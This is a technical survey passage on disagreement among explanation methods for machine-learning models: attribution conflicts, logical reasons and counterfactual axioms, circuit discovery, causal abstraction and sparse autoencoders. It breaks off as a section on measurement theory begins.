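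| Explainer | Income | Debts | Part of the interaction given to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute (adds a feature to the baseline) | 0.3 | 0.2 | none |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.4 | half |
| Occlusion (removes a feature from the input) | 0.7 | 0.6 | all |

Each row is perfect on some test. Occlusion exactly predicts the effect of removing one feature from the approved applicant, ArchAttribute the effect of adding one to the baseline, and SHAP the effect of adding both. A metric built on one of these tests will favour the matching explainer. (In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the choice of comparisons is one of three ways in which fidelity metrics differ, along with how they assess each comparison and how they combine the results.)

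If we merge income and debts into one group, all three explainers give the group 0.9 and account history 0, and they satisfy all three tests.

Laberge and Ahmad's algorithm, AGREED, searches for such groups automatically. Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers, describes the steps. The algorithm starts with single features or small image patches. It runs two explainers that need little compute (Occlusion and ArchAttribute for images) and measures how much their results differ for each feature or patch. It then takes the one with the largest difference, merges it with the one it interacts with most strongly, and repeats. In the loan model, the results differ by 0.4 for income, 0.4 for debts and 0 for account history, so the first merge gives the right groups.

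The summary reports three sets of experiments:

- On artificial data with known groups, AGREED recovered the groups, as did two existing algorithms.
- On marketing data, disagreement fell overall as the groups grew, including between explainers that the algorithm hadn't used to choose them. Three fidelity metrics that had ranked the explainers differently all moved towards zero error. The effect was stronger for a model built mostly from pairwise interactions than for boosted trees with more complicated ones.
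- On photographs, with three kinds of image network, AGREED's patches produced less disagreement and a lower error on a fidelity metric than a fixed grid or a standard segmentation method with patches of the same average size.

The second result is the most informative, because agreement between explainers that weren't used in the search suggests that the algorithm found real interactions. But agreement alone is easy to achieve. If all the features are in one group, every explainer that satisfies completeness gives that group the same score, f(x) − f(x′), which the user could have computed without an explainer. A fair comparison therefore has to keep group sizes fixed, as the experiment on photographs did.

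Stopping early leaves some of the disagreement unresolved. For the product x₁x₂x₃, with every feature at 1 and a zero baseline, the Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the first two features are merged, their group gets 1/2 instead of 2/3, the sum of their separate values, because it now counts as one player out of two. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* calls this mismatch an attribution conflict and traces it to particular interactions.

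Users may not learn what they want to know even from a perfect grouping. A score of 0.9 for "income and debts" doesn't show whether both are necessary for approval, and Laberge and Ahmad ask in slides for a talk how to interpret a group's contribution. For two features, a plot or a small table of the model's outputs can show whether both are necessary. For ten switches and one light, the only group that doesn't interact with anything outside it contains all ten switches, and a table of its outputs has 1,024 rows.

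*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Batiste Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) keeps the features separate and uses a tree to divide the inputs into regions where the features interact little. The loan model needs one split, on income. Parity with ten switches needs 512 regions, because the function is additive only in regions where at most one switch can vary.

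Neither approach removes disagreements that come from correlated features. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) names dependence between features as a second source of conflict and includes an example in which explainers disagree about a feature that enters the model linearly, with no interaction. Account history in the loan model is a similar case. It doesn't interact with any other feature, yet SHAP gave it 0 with a random baseline and 0.14 with the conditional one. Merging income with debts would not make those two methods agree about it.

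## Which demands on explanations by reasons conflict?

A bank can also explain a decision by listing facts about the applicant. The loan model refuses someone with a high income and heavy debts. The heavy debts are a *sufficient reason* for the refusal because they guarantee it whatever the other features are. A *necessary reason* is a fact, or set of facts, without which the decision would have been different. High income is necessary for approval but not sufficient, because the applicant also needs low debts. A *counterfactual* describes a change that would alter the decision, such as "if your debts had been low, we would have approved you".

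### Reasons for a whole class of decisions

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, Leila Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim study reasons for every decision of one kind, such as all rejections. In their example, a college considers whether applicants passed the entrance exam, are applying for the first time, have work experience and have good grades. It admits everyone who passed the exam, except first-time applicants with neither work experience nor good grades.

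Passing the exam is core to admission, because everyone the college admits has passed it. A fact is *relevant* to a decision if changing that fact alone would change the decision for at least one person who received it. Good grades are relevant to admission, since some first-time applicants need them, but they aren't core.

The paper's axioms include the three that conflicted in the loan model: Success (always give a reason), Coreness (mention only core facts) and Non-Triviality (give no empty reasons), which the paper calls Explainability. Another axiom, *Exhaustivity*, requires every relevant fact to appear in some reason. It conflicts with Coreness because it requires the explanation of admissions to mention good grades, which Coreness forbids.

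Coreness also conflicts with Success and Explainability together, as two rejected applicants show:

| | Exam | First application? | Work experience? | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | failed | no | yes | good |
| Applicant B | passed | yes | no | poor |

They have nothing in common, so no fact is core to rejection, just as none was core to refusal in the loan model.

Without Coreness, the other nine axioms in the paper are compatible. An explainer satisfies them all if it returns every minimal sufficient reason, meaning one that would no longer guarantee the decision if it lost any of its facts. Rejection has two: "failed the exam", and "first application, no work experience and poor grades". Admission has three, each combining a pass in the exam with one other fact: an earlier application, work experience or good grades. (The paper lists longer reasons for admission, copied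 from the college's rules, which contain superfluous facts.)

Three of the axioms together imply that reasons are sufficient. They require that each reason fit someone who got the decision, that everyone who got the decision fit at least one reason for it, and that reasons for different decisions never fit the same person. If a reason for admission fit a rejected applicant, that applicant would also fit a reason for rejection, which the last requirement forbids. Irreducibility, which bans superfluous facts, then makes the reasons minimal.

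These four axioms don't quite single out the explainer that returns *all* minimal sufficient reasons, although Amgoud and Ben-Naim state that they do. Suppose a lender requires a guarantor from students and a salary from everyone else. "Has a guarantor and a salary" is a minimal sufficient reason for approval, but an explainer can omit it and still satisfy the axioms, because every applicant with both also fits either "student with a guarantor" or "non-student with a salary".

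Keeping Coreness instead leads to necessary reasons. This works well for admission, where the reason is "passed the exam", but it leaves the college with no reason to give rejected applicants, who are the most likely to ask for one.

### Reasons drawn from a sample

To confirm that a reason is sufficient, one has to rule out counterexamples among all possible inputs. This problem is co-NP-complete, which means that every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Practical tools usually check the reason against a sample instead, because that takes time proportional to the size of the sample. Amgoud and colleagues worked out the drawbacks of relying on a sample.

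One example uses data on 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes. Every animal in the data that gives milk is a mammal, so "gives milk" is a valid reason for classifying the antelope as a mammal, and "has feathers" is similarly a valid reason for classifying the crow as a bird. But an animal that gave milk and had feathers would fit both reasons, so the two reasons together violate Coherence.

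Choosing other reasons doesn't always avoid the problem. Suppose a sample contains only an antelope, a crow and a frog, and the only features are milk and feathers. The frog gives no milk and has no feathers, so "no feathers" can't explain the antelope and "no milk" can't explain the crow. The only valid reasons without superfluous facts are "gives milk" and "has feathers", which conflict. So no explainer can always answer, use only facts about the animal in question, avoid superfluous facts, and stay coherent. Returning every valid reason would also violate Coherence, since the list would include these two.

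Irreducible reasons also change as the sample grows. Suppose a sample from the loan model contains an approved applicant with a high income and low debts, and a refused applicant with a low income and low debts. The only irreducible reason for the approval is "high income". If the bank adds a refused applicant with a high income and heavy debts, that reason becomes invalid and "high income and low debts" replaces it. One axiom forbids reasons from disappearing when the sample grows, and another forbids new ones from appearing. Irreducibility conflicts with each of them if the explainer must always give a valid reason from the applicant's own data.

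Amgoud and colleagues describe several explainers that always return an explanation and stay coherent. The simplest returns the whole input, which is useless as an explanation. Their "irrefutable" explainer keeps only reasons that don't clash with any valid reason for another class. For the antelope, one such reason lists 14 of the 16 features, including four legs, a tail and the absence of venom. It stops being irrefutable if any of the 14 is left out.

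Another option is to fit a decision tree that agrees with the model on the whole sample, then give sufficient reasons for the tree's decisions. On the zoo data, the tree tests for milk first, so every reason for classing an animal as a bird has to include "no milk", which removes the clash. These reasons can be short, but they are guaranteed only for the tree, which may disagree with the model on animals outside the sample. The explanations are therefore more coherent but somewhat less faithful to the model.

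### Nine axioms for counterfactuals

Amgoud and Cooper study explanations of how a decision could have been different. Besides Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness, they use six axioms:

- *Equivalence*: applicants with the same decision get the same reasons.
- *Feasibility*: a reason contains only facts that are true of the applicant.
- *Sceptical Validity*: altering exactly the facts in the reason changes the decision, whatever the new values are.
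- *Novelty*: a reason contains only facts that are not true of the applicant.
- *Strong Validity*: nobody who fits the reason gets the applicant's decision.
- *Weak Validity*: giving the applicant the facts in the reason changes the decision.

They prove that seven sets of axioms are incompatible. All seven include Success:

| Axioms that conflict with Success | Source of the conflict |
|---|---|
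| Non-Triviality, Coreness | A decision may have no core facts. |
| Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | One new value may change the decision while another doesn't. |
| Novelty, Strong Validity | New facts may work only in combination with facts the applicant already has. |
| Non-Triviality, Feasibility, Novelty | A fact can't be both true and untrue of the applicant. |
| Feasibility, Weak Validity | Giving applicants facts they already have changes nothing. |
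| Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Feasibility | Two people with the same decision may have nothing in common. |
| Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Novelty | Two people with the same decision may cover every possible value between them. |

The conflicts in the fourth and fifth rows follow from the definitions alone, so they hold for every model. The others arise only for some models. For the second row, Amgoud and Cooper use a classifier that recommends outings. For a friend who likes reading, it recommends the cinema on a freezing day. Hot weather would change the recommendation to the beach, but mild weather would leave it at the cinema. If the friend liked skiing instead of reading, the recommendation would change to the mountains, but if the friend liked climbing, it would stay the same. Changing both features doesn't always work either, since the classifier also recommends the cinema to a skier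 on a mild day. So no feature or combination of features is certain to change the recommendation when altered.

Every other combination of axioms is possible, apart from those that leave out an axiom implied by the rest. The proof needs only five explainers:

| What the explainer returns | Axioms it satisfies |
|---|---|
| No reasons | All except Success |
| One empty reason | Success, Equivalence, Feasibility, Coreness, Novelty |
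| Every combination of facts that rules out the applicant's decision | Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and all three validity axioms |
| For each person with another decision, the applicant's facts that the person lacks | Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility |
| For each person with another decision, the person's facts that the applicant lacks | Success, Non-Triviality, Novelty, Sceptical Validity, Weak Validity |

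Any combination without Success fits the first row. A combination with Success but not Non-Triviality fits the second row, because it can't contain a validity axiom, each of which implies Non-Triviality. If a combination includes both Success and Non-Triviality, adding Feasibility rules out all six remaining axioms, and adding Novelty rules out all but Sceptical and Weak Validity. Without Feasibility or Novelty, the combination can't include Coreness either, because Coreness implies Feasibility, and the third row covers the rest.

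The first two explainers are useless, as Amgoud and Cooper acknowledge. The last explainer satisfies Sceptical Validity only trivially, because its reasons contain no facts about the applicant, so there is nothing to alter and the axiom can't fail.

The axioms separate five types of counterfactual. Here they are for the refused applicant with a high income, heavy debts and a long account history, leaving out reasons with superfluous facts:

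| Type | Meaning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Facts shared by everyone with the decision | none |
| Local necessary | The applicant's facts that, if altered, always change the decision | heavy debts |
| Global sufficient | Facts that rule out the decision for anyone | high income and low debts |
| Sceptical sufficient | Facts new to the applicant that rule out the decision for anyone | none |
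| Credulous sufficient | Facts new to the applicant that change this applicant's decision | low debts |

"Sufficient" here means sufficient to *avoid* the decision. Low debts are only a credulous reason because they wouldn't help someone with a low income.

Nearly all existing counterfactual tools return credulous sufficient reasons and differ mainly in whether they prefer the fewest changes or the smallest distance. Such reasons always exist in principle, but a tool may find none if it can suggest only changes people can make, which rules out lowering their age. Amgoud and Cooper suggest that necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people better because one short reason can stand for many possible changes. Necessary reasons are therefore good for identifying the problem but less useful for fixing it, since "your debts are too high" doesn't tell an applicant how much to repay.

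### Do Shapley values track logical relevance?

Minimal sufficient reasons can be used to test attributions. In this literature, a feature is relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason for it, and irrelevant otherwise. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a decision tree with four yes-or-no features in which the only irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value in absolute value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with arbitrarily many features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* reports the reverse error, in which relevant features have a Shapley value of zero.

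For example, suppose a monitor reports a fault when exactly one of three sensors is on, unless someone has muted it. It is currently not muted, all three sensors are off, and it reports nothing. The only minimal sufficient reason for the silence is that all three sensors are off, so the mute switch is irrelevant. But if all 16 settings are equally likely in the baseline, the Shapley values are +0.17 for "not muted" and −0.12 for each sensor.

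The number for the mute switch is correct. The monitor reports a fault in 3 of the 16 settings, and learning that nobody has muted it doubles the probability of a reported fault from 3/16 to 3/8. Shapley values average such changes over every order of learning the facts, including orders in which the state of the sensors is still unknown. Logical relevance concerns only what is needed to guarantee the decision. A defender of Shapley values can therefore reply that the two methods measure different things. The number is also consistent with the dummy axiom, because the switch affects the monitor's output in other settings.

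A defender could add that the sign is informative, though this defence doesn't always work. "Not muted" has a positive value, so it makes a fault report more likely, and a careful reader wouldn't take it as a reason for the silence. But suppose a monitor with two sensors reports a fault in normal mode when exactly one sensor is on, and in test mode when at least one is on. In normal mode with both sensors off, the mode is irrelevant to the silence, yet it gets −0.04, the same sign as the sensors.

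Marques-Silva and Huang argue that a flawed ranking of features would make Shapley values untrustworthy for explanation. Their examples support the narrower conclusion that a feature's high Shapley value doesn't show that the decision depended on it. This still matters, because many SHAP users probably read the top-ranked feature as the reason for a decision.

### Turning reasons into scores

A single decision can have a huge number of minimal sufficient reasons. If 21 people vote unanimously for a proposal that needs a simple majority, any 11 of them are a minimal sufficient reason for its success, which makes 352,716 reasons. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, propose condensing the reasons into one score per feature. ("Abductive explanation" is another name for a minimal sufficient reason.) They study three scores:

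- The *Holler-Packel index* counts the reasons that contain the feature.
- The *Deegan-Packel index* also counts them, but a reason with k features counts as 1/k.
- The *Responsibility index* is 1/k for the smallest reason that contains the feature.

In one of their examples, a lender's refusal has three minimal sufficient reasons: age and credit score; age and bank balance; and bank balance, credit score and the purpose of the loan. The definitions give these scores:

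| Index | Age | Bank balance | Credit score | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Responsibility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

(The paper prints the first two rows divided by 8.) Only the Deegan-Packel index ranks age strictly first. All three indices give a score of zero to features that appear in no reason, so the mute switch would score zero.

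Biradar and colleagues characterise each index with its own set of axioms. The Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel indices share three: irrelevant features score zero, the order in which the features are listed doesn't matter, and a feature's score depends only on the reasons that contain it and never falls when more reasons contain it. The fourth axiom fixes the total of the scores. For Deegan-Packel the total is the number of reasons, which is a natural choice. For Holler-Packel it is defined as the sum of the Holler-Packel scores, so the characterisation gives little independent support for that index.

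No score can satisfy the three shared axioms and always add up to 1. Suppose a decision has one reason, which consists of features 1 and 2. If the scores add up to 1, each feature scores 1/2 by symmetry. Suppose another decision has that reason and a second one, consisting of features 3 and 4. Features 1 and 2 still appear in the same reasons as before, so they keep their scores of 1/2. By the same argument, features 3 and 4 also score 1/2 each, and the total is 2. This conflict depends on the assumption that reasons without a feature can't affect its score. Dividing all the scores by their total would make them add up to 1, but discovering a second reason would then lower the scores of features 1 and 2.

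Biradar and colleagues tested the indices on models built to deceive LIME and SHAP. One model, trained on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, used race for realistic inputs and two meaningless features for unrealistic ones. LIME never ranked race among the top three features in the version aimed at LIME, and SHAP ranked it first for 42% of defendants in the version aimed at SHAP. The three indices ranked race first for at least 84% of defendants in both versions. The Responsibility index did so most often, for 92% and 95%, but it often produces ties. In the version aimed at LIME, it also ranked each meaningless feature first for 60% of defendants, so race must have shared first place for over half of them.

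The scores also lose information about how facts combine. Suppose one bank approves anyone who has either a high income and low debts, or savings and a guarantor. Another approves anyone who has either a high income and savings, or low debts and a guarantor. For an applicant with all four advantages, every index gives all four features the same score at both banks. But if the applicant lost the savings and the guarantor, only the first bank would still approve the loan.

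## Do the same conflicts arise when explaining a network's internal mechanisms?

The explanations in earlier sections treat a model as a function from inputs to outputs. This section is about *mechanistic interpretability*, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

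In this field, a "feature" is usually a property that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in an image, rather than an input such as income. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define an internal feature as a direction in the space of activations, the numbers that neurons produce while the network runs. One neuron often responds to several unrelated properties, so interpreting neurons one at a time can be misleading.

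### Three criteria for a circuit

The circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the part of GPT-2 small that picks the right name, consists of 26 attention heads, components that move information between words. Besides the knockout test for completeness, the paper introduced two other criteria. With M, C and F again standing for the whole network, the circuit and performance on the task, they are:

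- *Fidelity*: |F(C) − F(M)| is small.
- *Minimality*: for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. In other words, v matters at least once the components in K are gone.

The whole network always satisfies fidelity and completeness, just as the constant explainer always satisfies stability. Minimality is supposed to exclude the whole network, but doesn't always. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a network that adds up the outputs of three components. Component A does the task by itself, and the other two always output +1 and −1. Removing either constant component alone ruins the result, so the full network counts as minimal. Component A alone also satisfies all three criteria, with a third of the components. If the two constants are treated as a single component, the full network is no longer minimal,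 so whether it passes depends on how finely researchers divide it.

Completeness can also conflict with sparsity, because a complete circuit has to include every backup. In the earlier example of two parallel sub-circuits, a circuit that left out the backup failed the knockout test. Niels and Iván think one can argue either way about whether a circuit should include every backup.

Backups also make the choice of a small circuit arbitrary. If a task has ten steps and the network has two interchangeable components for each step, then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different circuits of ten components reproduce the behaviour. This resembles the Rashomon property, except that the conflicting explanations are circuits in one model.

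To remove a component, researchers also have to choose what to put in its place, much as they have to choose a value for an absent feature when using an attribution method. They can use zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on some other input. Suppose a circuit leaves out a component that always outputs 5. Replacing its output with zero may greatly reduce the circuit's performance, while replacing it with the output for another input changes nothing.

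### How hard is it to find a small circuit?

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which makes about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads, too many to test. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether circuits can be found without testing every set. They studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of modern language models, and treated each neuron as a component. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when run by itself.

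Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete for a single input. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it on that input, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder. Even checking a proposed circuit then requires showing that it matches the network on every input.

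The problem remains hard even when the number of layers is limited. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation in any of the five senses that Adolfi and colleagues consider, such as always coming within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit. Counting the sufficient circuits for an input is also hard, so a researcher who finds one may be unable to tell how many others exist. The same techniques show that finding a small sufficient reason, in the sense of the previous section, is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer.

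These theorems cover the worst case, and the problems might be easier for trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this, but they point out that software for solving logical puzzles handles many NP-complete problems in practice. Such software might help with the single-input version.

Researchers can also ask for less. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out four grades of minimality, where a circuit "breaks" if it no longer matches the network:

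| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit. |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it. |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it. |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit in the network would do. |

For a single input, it is easy to find a quasi-minimal circuit by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last one. Repeatedly deleting any neuron whose removal doesn't change the output gives a locally minimal circuit, and the number of runs needed is at most about the square of the number of neurons. But this search can't reduce the three-component network above to component A, because removing either constant alone breaks the circuit.

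Adolfi and colleagues use quasi-minimality to explain the mixed record of automated tools that go through components one at a time, removing those whose removal has little effect. These tools run quickly and can find parts that matter, but the circuits they return may also include many unnecessary parts.

### Four axioms for a description of a network

A circuit shows where a computation happens, but a full description must also specify what each part computes. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues propose axioms for such descriptions. Suppose the network and its description have the same number of steps, with the description's steps labeled D₁, D₂ and so on. The network's steps produce activations, while the description's steps produce symbols, such as "true" or "false". For each step i, a map αᵢ translates the activations after that step into symbols,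 and a map γᵢ translates symbols back into activations.

Write aᵢ for the network's activations after step i, and sᵢ for the symbols that the description reaches after step i when it runs by itself from the start. For a random input, each of these must hold with probability at least 1 − ε at every step:

- *Prefix equivalence*: αᵢ(aᵢ) = sᵢ, so the description has reached the right symbols.
- *Component equivalence*: αᵢ(aᵢ) = Dᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)), so step i of the description is right if it starts from the network's own previous state.
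- *Prefix replaceability*: if the rest of the network continues from γᵢ(sᵢ) instead of aᵢ, the final output stays the same.
- *Component replaceability*: the output also stays the same if the rest of the network continues from γᵢ(Dᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁))).

The component axioms test each step separately, so they don't measure how errors accumulate. If each step is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the description can be wrong on up to iε of them after i steps. With an error of 1% per step, the bound reaches 100% after 100 steps and guarantees nothing. Even if the errors were independent, the description would be guaranteed correct on only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of inputs. For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues derive a comparable bound only under strong extra assumptions, including that every step of the network is reversible.

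They tried the axioms on a small network that decides whether a logical formula can be true. A typical formula begins "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)". Each formula has ten such clauses and up to five variables, and the network was right on 99.76% of test formulas. By their account, the network uses brute force: the first block reads the clauses, then 34 neurons check the formula against the 32 ways of assigning true or false to five variables, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

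Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons in two ways. The simple version lists the assignments that switch each neuron on. The other uses small decision trees, which can also include assignments that switch a neuron off. They measured these errors (as upper limits of 95% confidence intervals):

| Axiom | Reading the clauses | Neurons, simple lists | Neurons, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
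| Prefix equivalence | under 0.01% | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple description is worse at predicting the neurons but better at preserving the output. So it is more faithful to what the network does and less faithful to how the network does it. (The equivalence errors look large partly because a single wrong neuron out of 34 counts against the whole formula.)

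To test how errors spread, the researchers replaced 1% of the clauses in the description with random ones, which corrupts nearly 10% of formulas. Component equivalence for the later steps didn't change, because that axiom tests each step starting from the network's own state. But with decision trees, the prefix error rose from 18.2% to 21.2% at the neurons and from 1.3% to 3.2% at the output, so the prefix axioms caught a problem that the later component tests missed. Although errors can compound, in this network they mostly shrank on the way to the output, because the final step needs only one active neuron to get a satisfiable formula right.

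### How much depends on the maps?

Some of these results depend on choices that the axioms leave open. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as "on" if its activation is above 0.5, but they convert "on" back into an activation of 2. Without this amplification, the replaceability error for the decision trees rises from 1.3% to 24.9%. Counting "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as different clauses raises the equivalence error for reading the clauses from under 0.01% to 85%. Ignoring the order is reasonable because it makes no difference in logic, but the axioms don't specify whether to do so.

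Their second case study depends even more on such a choice. Earlier researchers found that a small network adds numbers modulo 113 by combining sines and cosines. Palumbo and colleagues confirm this description with an error below 0.04%, but for the middle step they count two states as equal whenever both lead to the same later results. When they instead round the numbers in that step to one decimal place, the equivalence error is 100%. The low error is therefore better evidence about the effects of the middle step than about the numbers inside it.

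A map can even supply a computation that the network doesn't perform. Suppose a network stores 1/x but is described as storing x. The map α(a) = 1/a makes the description fit perfectly. A linear map can't do this, because m/x + c equals x for at most two values of x. If only linear maps are allowed, the axioms can therefore distinguish a network that stores x from one that stores 1/x.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

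The same freedom causes problems for *causal abstraction*, a framework for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers make corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network, then check whether the outputs still match.

If a sentence says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave it to, the next word should be "Juana". One algorithm for this task has a variable that records whether the giver is the person named first or second. If we replace the variable's value with its value from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver, the algorithm answers "Kristi". The researcher then makes the corresponding swap inside the network and checks whether it also answers "Kristi". The share of such tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

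To make the swap, the researcher has to know where the network stores the variable. An alignment map rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, without losing information, and assigns some of them to the variable. A common method trains the map so that as many swaps as possible succeed. The map is usually linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, causal abstraction can't distinguish between algorithms. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

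- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, as long as the swapped values come from runs on real inputs. Roughly, the second assumption means the map can identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself. The third means that, after a swap, the map can set the activations to values that lead to the algorithm's output.

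The paper's summary states that any network can match any algorithm, but the theorem covers only algorithms that give the same outputs as the network. Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps for language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models could do the names task after training. With a complex enough map, however, the algorithm reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so they fall outside the theorem, and the accuracy must have come from the map.

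A map that exists in theory may still be hard to find. In a different task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items agreed, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. One candidate algorithm stayed near 50% accuracy, about what guessing would give, whichever type of map Sutter and colleagues used. They suspect that even their most complex map was too small for this algorithm.

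Several restrictions, such as allowing only linear maps, can make causal abstraction informative again. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy on the names task only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress. But using them assumes that the network stores information linearly, and there is strong evidence that it stores some concepts in other ways. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

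Another safeguard is to test the map on unfamiliar material. The complex maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that hadn't appeared in training. A researcher can also run the method on an untrained network, where a high score is a warning, or count the map as part of the explanation, so a complex map makes the explanation longer. Counting the map would close the loophole from the section on length, in which an interpreter that already contains ten chatbots can "explain" one of them with a single number. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for how much complexity a given gain in accuracy is worth.

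### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons respond to several properties at once, researchers need some other way to find internal features. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector a as a weighted sum of a few of them. In its basic form, training minimises

‖a − Σ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ,

where the dⱼ are directions of length 1 and the zⱼ are weights that can't be negative. The first term measures the reconstruction error, which is a form of fidelity. The second rewards sparsity, and λ sets its importance.

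The two terms conflict even when an activation consists of just one dictionary direction with strength s. The weight that minimises the total is then s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a weight of 0.9, and one of strength 0.05 gets a weight of zero. Some designs avoid this shrinkage by fixing the number of active features at k, but then they can't exactly rebuild an activation that needs more than k. The error that a given level of sparsity causes in a real language model has to be measured.

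Sparsity can distort the features even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a network represents "animal" by a direction p and "dog" by a perpendicular direction c, both of length 1. Its activation for a cat is p and its activation for a dog is p + c. Two dictionaries can rebuild both exactly:

| Dictionary | Weights for a cat | Weights for a dog | Sum of weights for a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
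| p and c | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | 1, 0 | 0, √2 | 1.41 |

The penalty favours the second dictionary, in which the "animal" feature stays off for dogs. Researchers call this *feature absorption*, because the more specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. Someone who used the "animal" feature to detect animals would miss every dog, and the reconstruction error would not reveal the problem. This conflict between sparsity and fidelity to the network's own features follows from the arithmetic whenever one property implies another in this way. How often absorption happens in practice is again an empirical question.

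Dictionaries can also change from one training run to the next. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that sparse autoencoders don't give a unique breakdown of a network's activity. They also cite a 2026 finding that individual features may be unstable across independently trained autoencoders, although the subspaces the features occupy are reproducible. These findings are empirical and have not been proved for every network.

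Both can be true, as in the example of dogs and cats, where the two dictionaries disagree about the second feature but their directions span the same plane. A cautious researcher could therefore report the plane without committing to individual directions, much as Laberge and colleagues report only the feature comparisons on which all good models agree. However, a plane is harder to name than a single direction such as "dog".

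### From measurements to mechanisms

Since several descriptions can pass the same tests, Hu and colleagues ask what each kind of evidence entitles a researcher to conclude. Drawing on the history of neuroscience, they start from the premise that every finding depends on how researchers measure it, and add five principles:

- Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons, circuits or patterns across many neurons, as a hypothesis.
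- Distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses.
- Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
- Distinguish the roles of components from the way those roles fit together.
- Look for what stays the same across training runs and models, and reconsider the original hypothesis in that light.

Each principle rules out an inference that researchers might otherwise make. For example, a researcher may read the grammatical number of a noun from a network's activations even though the network never uses that information. If removing an attention head lowers performance, the head matters, but the size of the drop is a poor guide to its role because later components may partly compensate for the removal. The last principle is a sensible response to non-uniqueness. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent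 across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed.

These principles are looser than axioms. They have no formulas or error rates, so nobody can prove that they conflict, and nobody can use them to show that a description is correct. They are more useful for deciding which experiment to run next.

Their example of how roles fit together comes from mice preparing a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced it in both halves, its activity didn't recover before it was time to move. So either half can keep the plan going and restore it in the other, which silencing only one half at a time could not have revealed.

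Artificial networks with backups need similar experiments. Palumbo and colleagues note that if two parts of a network do the same job and a description gets one of them wrong, the other can hide the mistake when tests replace one part at a time. They sketch a further axiom that involves replacing several parts at once, but there is no efficient way to test it yet. Testing two possible backups takes only three experiments: removing the first, the second, and both. For the 26 attention heads in the GPT-2 circuit, there are about 67 million combinations to remove.

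## What would make a score a measurement of explanation quality?

Many comparisons in earlier sections relied on scores for fidelity, stability and other qualities. Measurement theory addresses whether such scores measure anything. Psychologists contributed much to it because they study things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. One branch concerns which arithmetic makes sense for a set of scores. Another, called test theory, concerns whether a score is *reliable*, meaning that it gives consistent results, and *valid*, meaning that it measures the intended quality, which psychologists call the *construct*.

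### Which arithmetic makes sense?

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Stevens sorted scales into four types, according to which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning:

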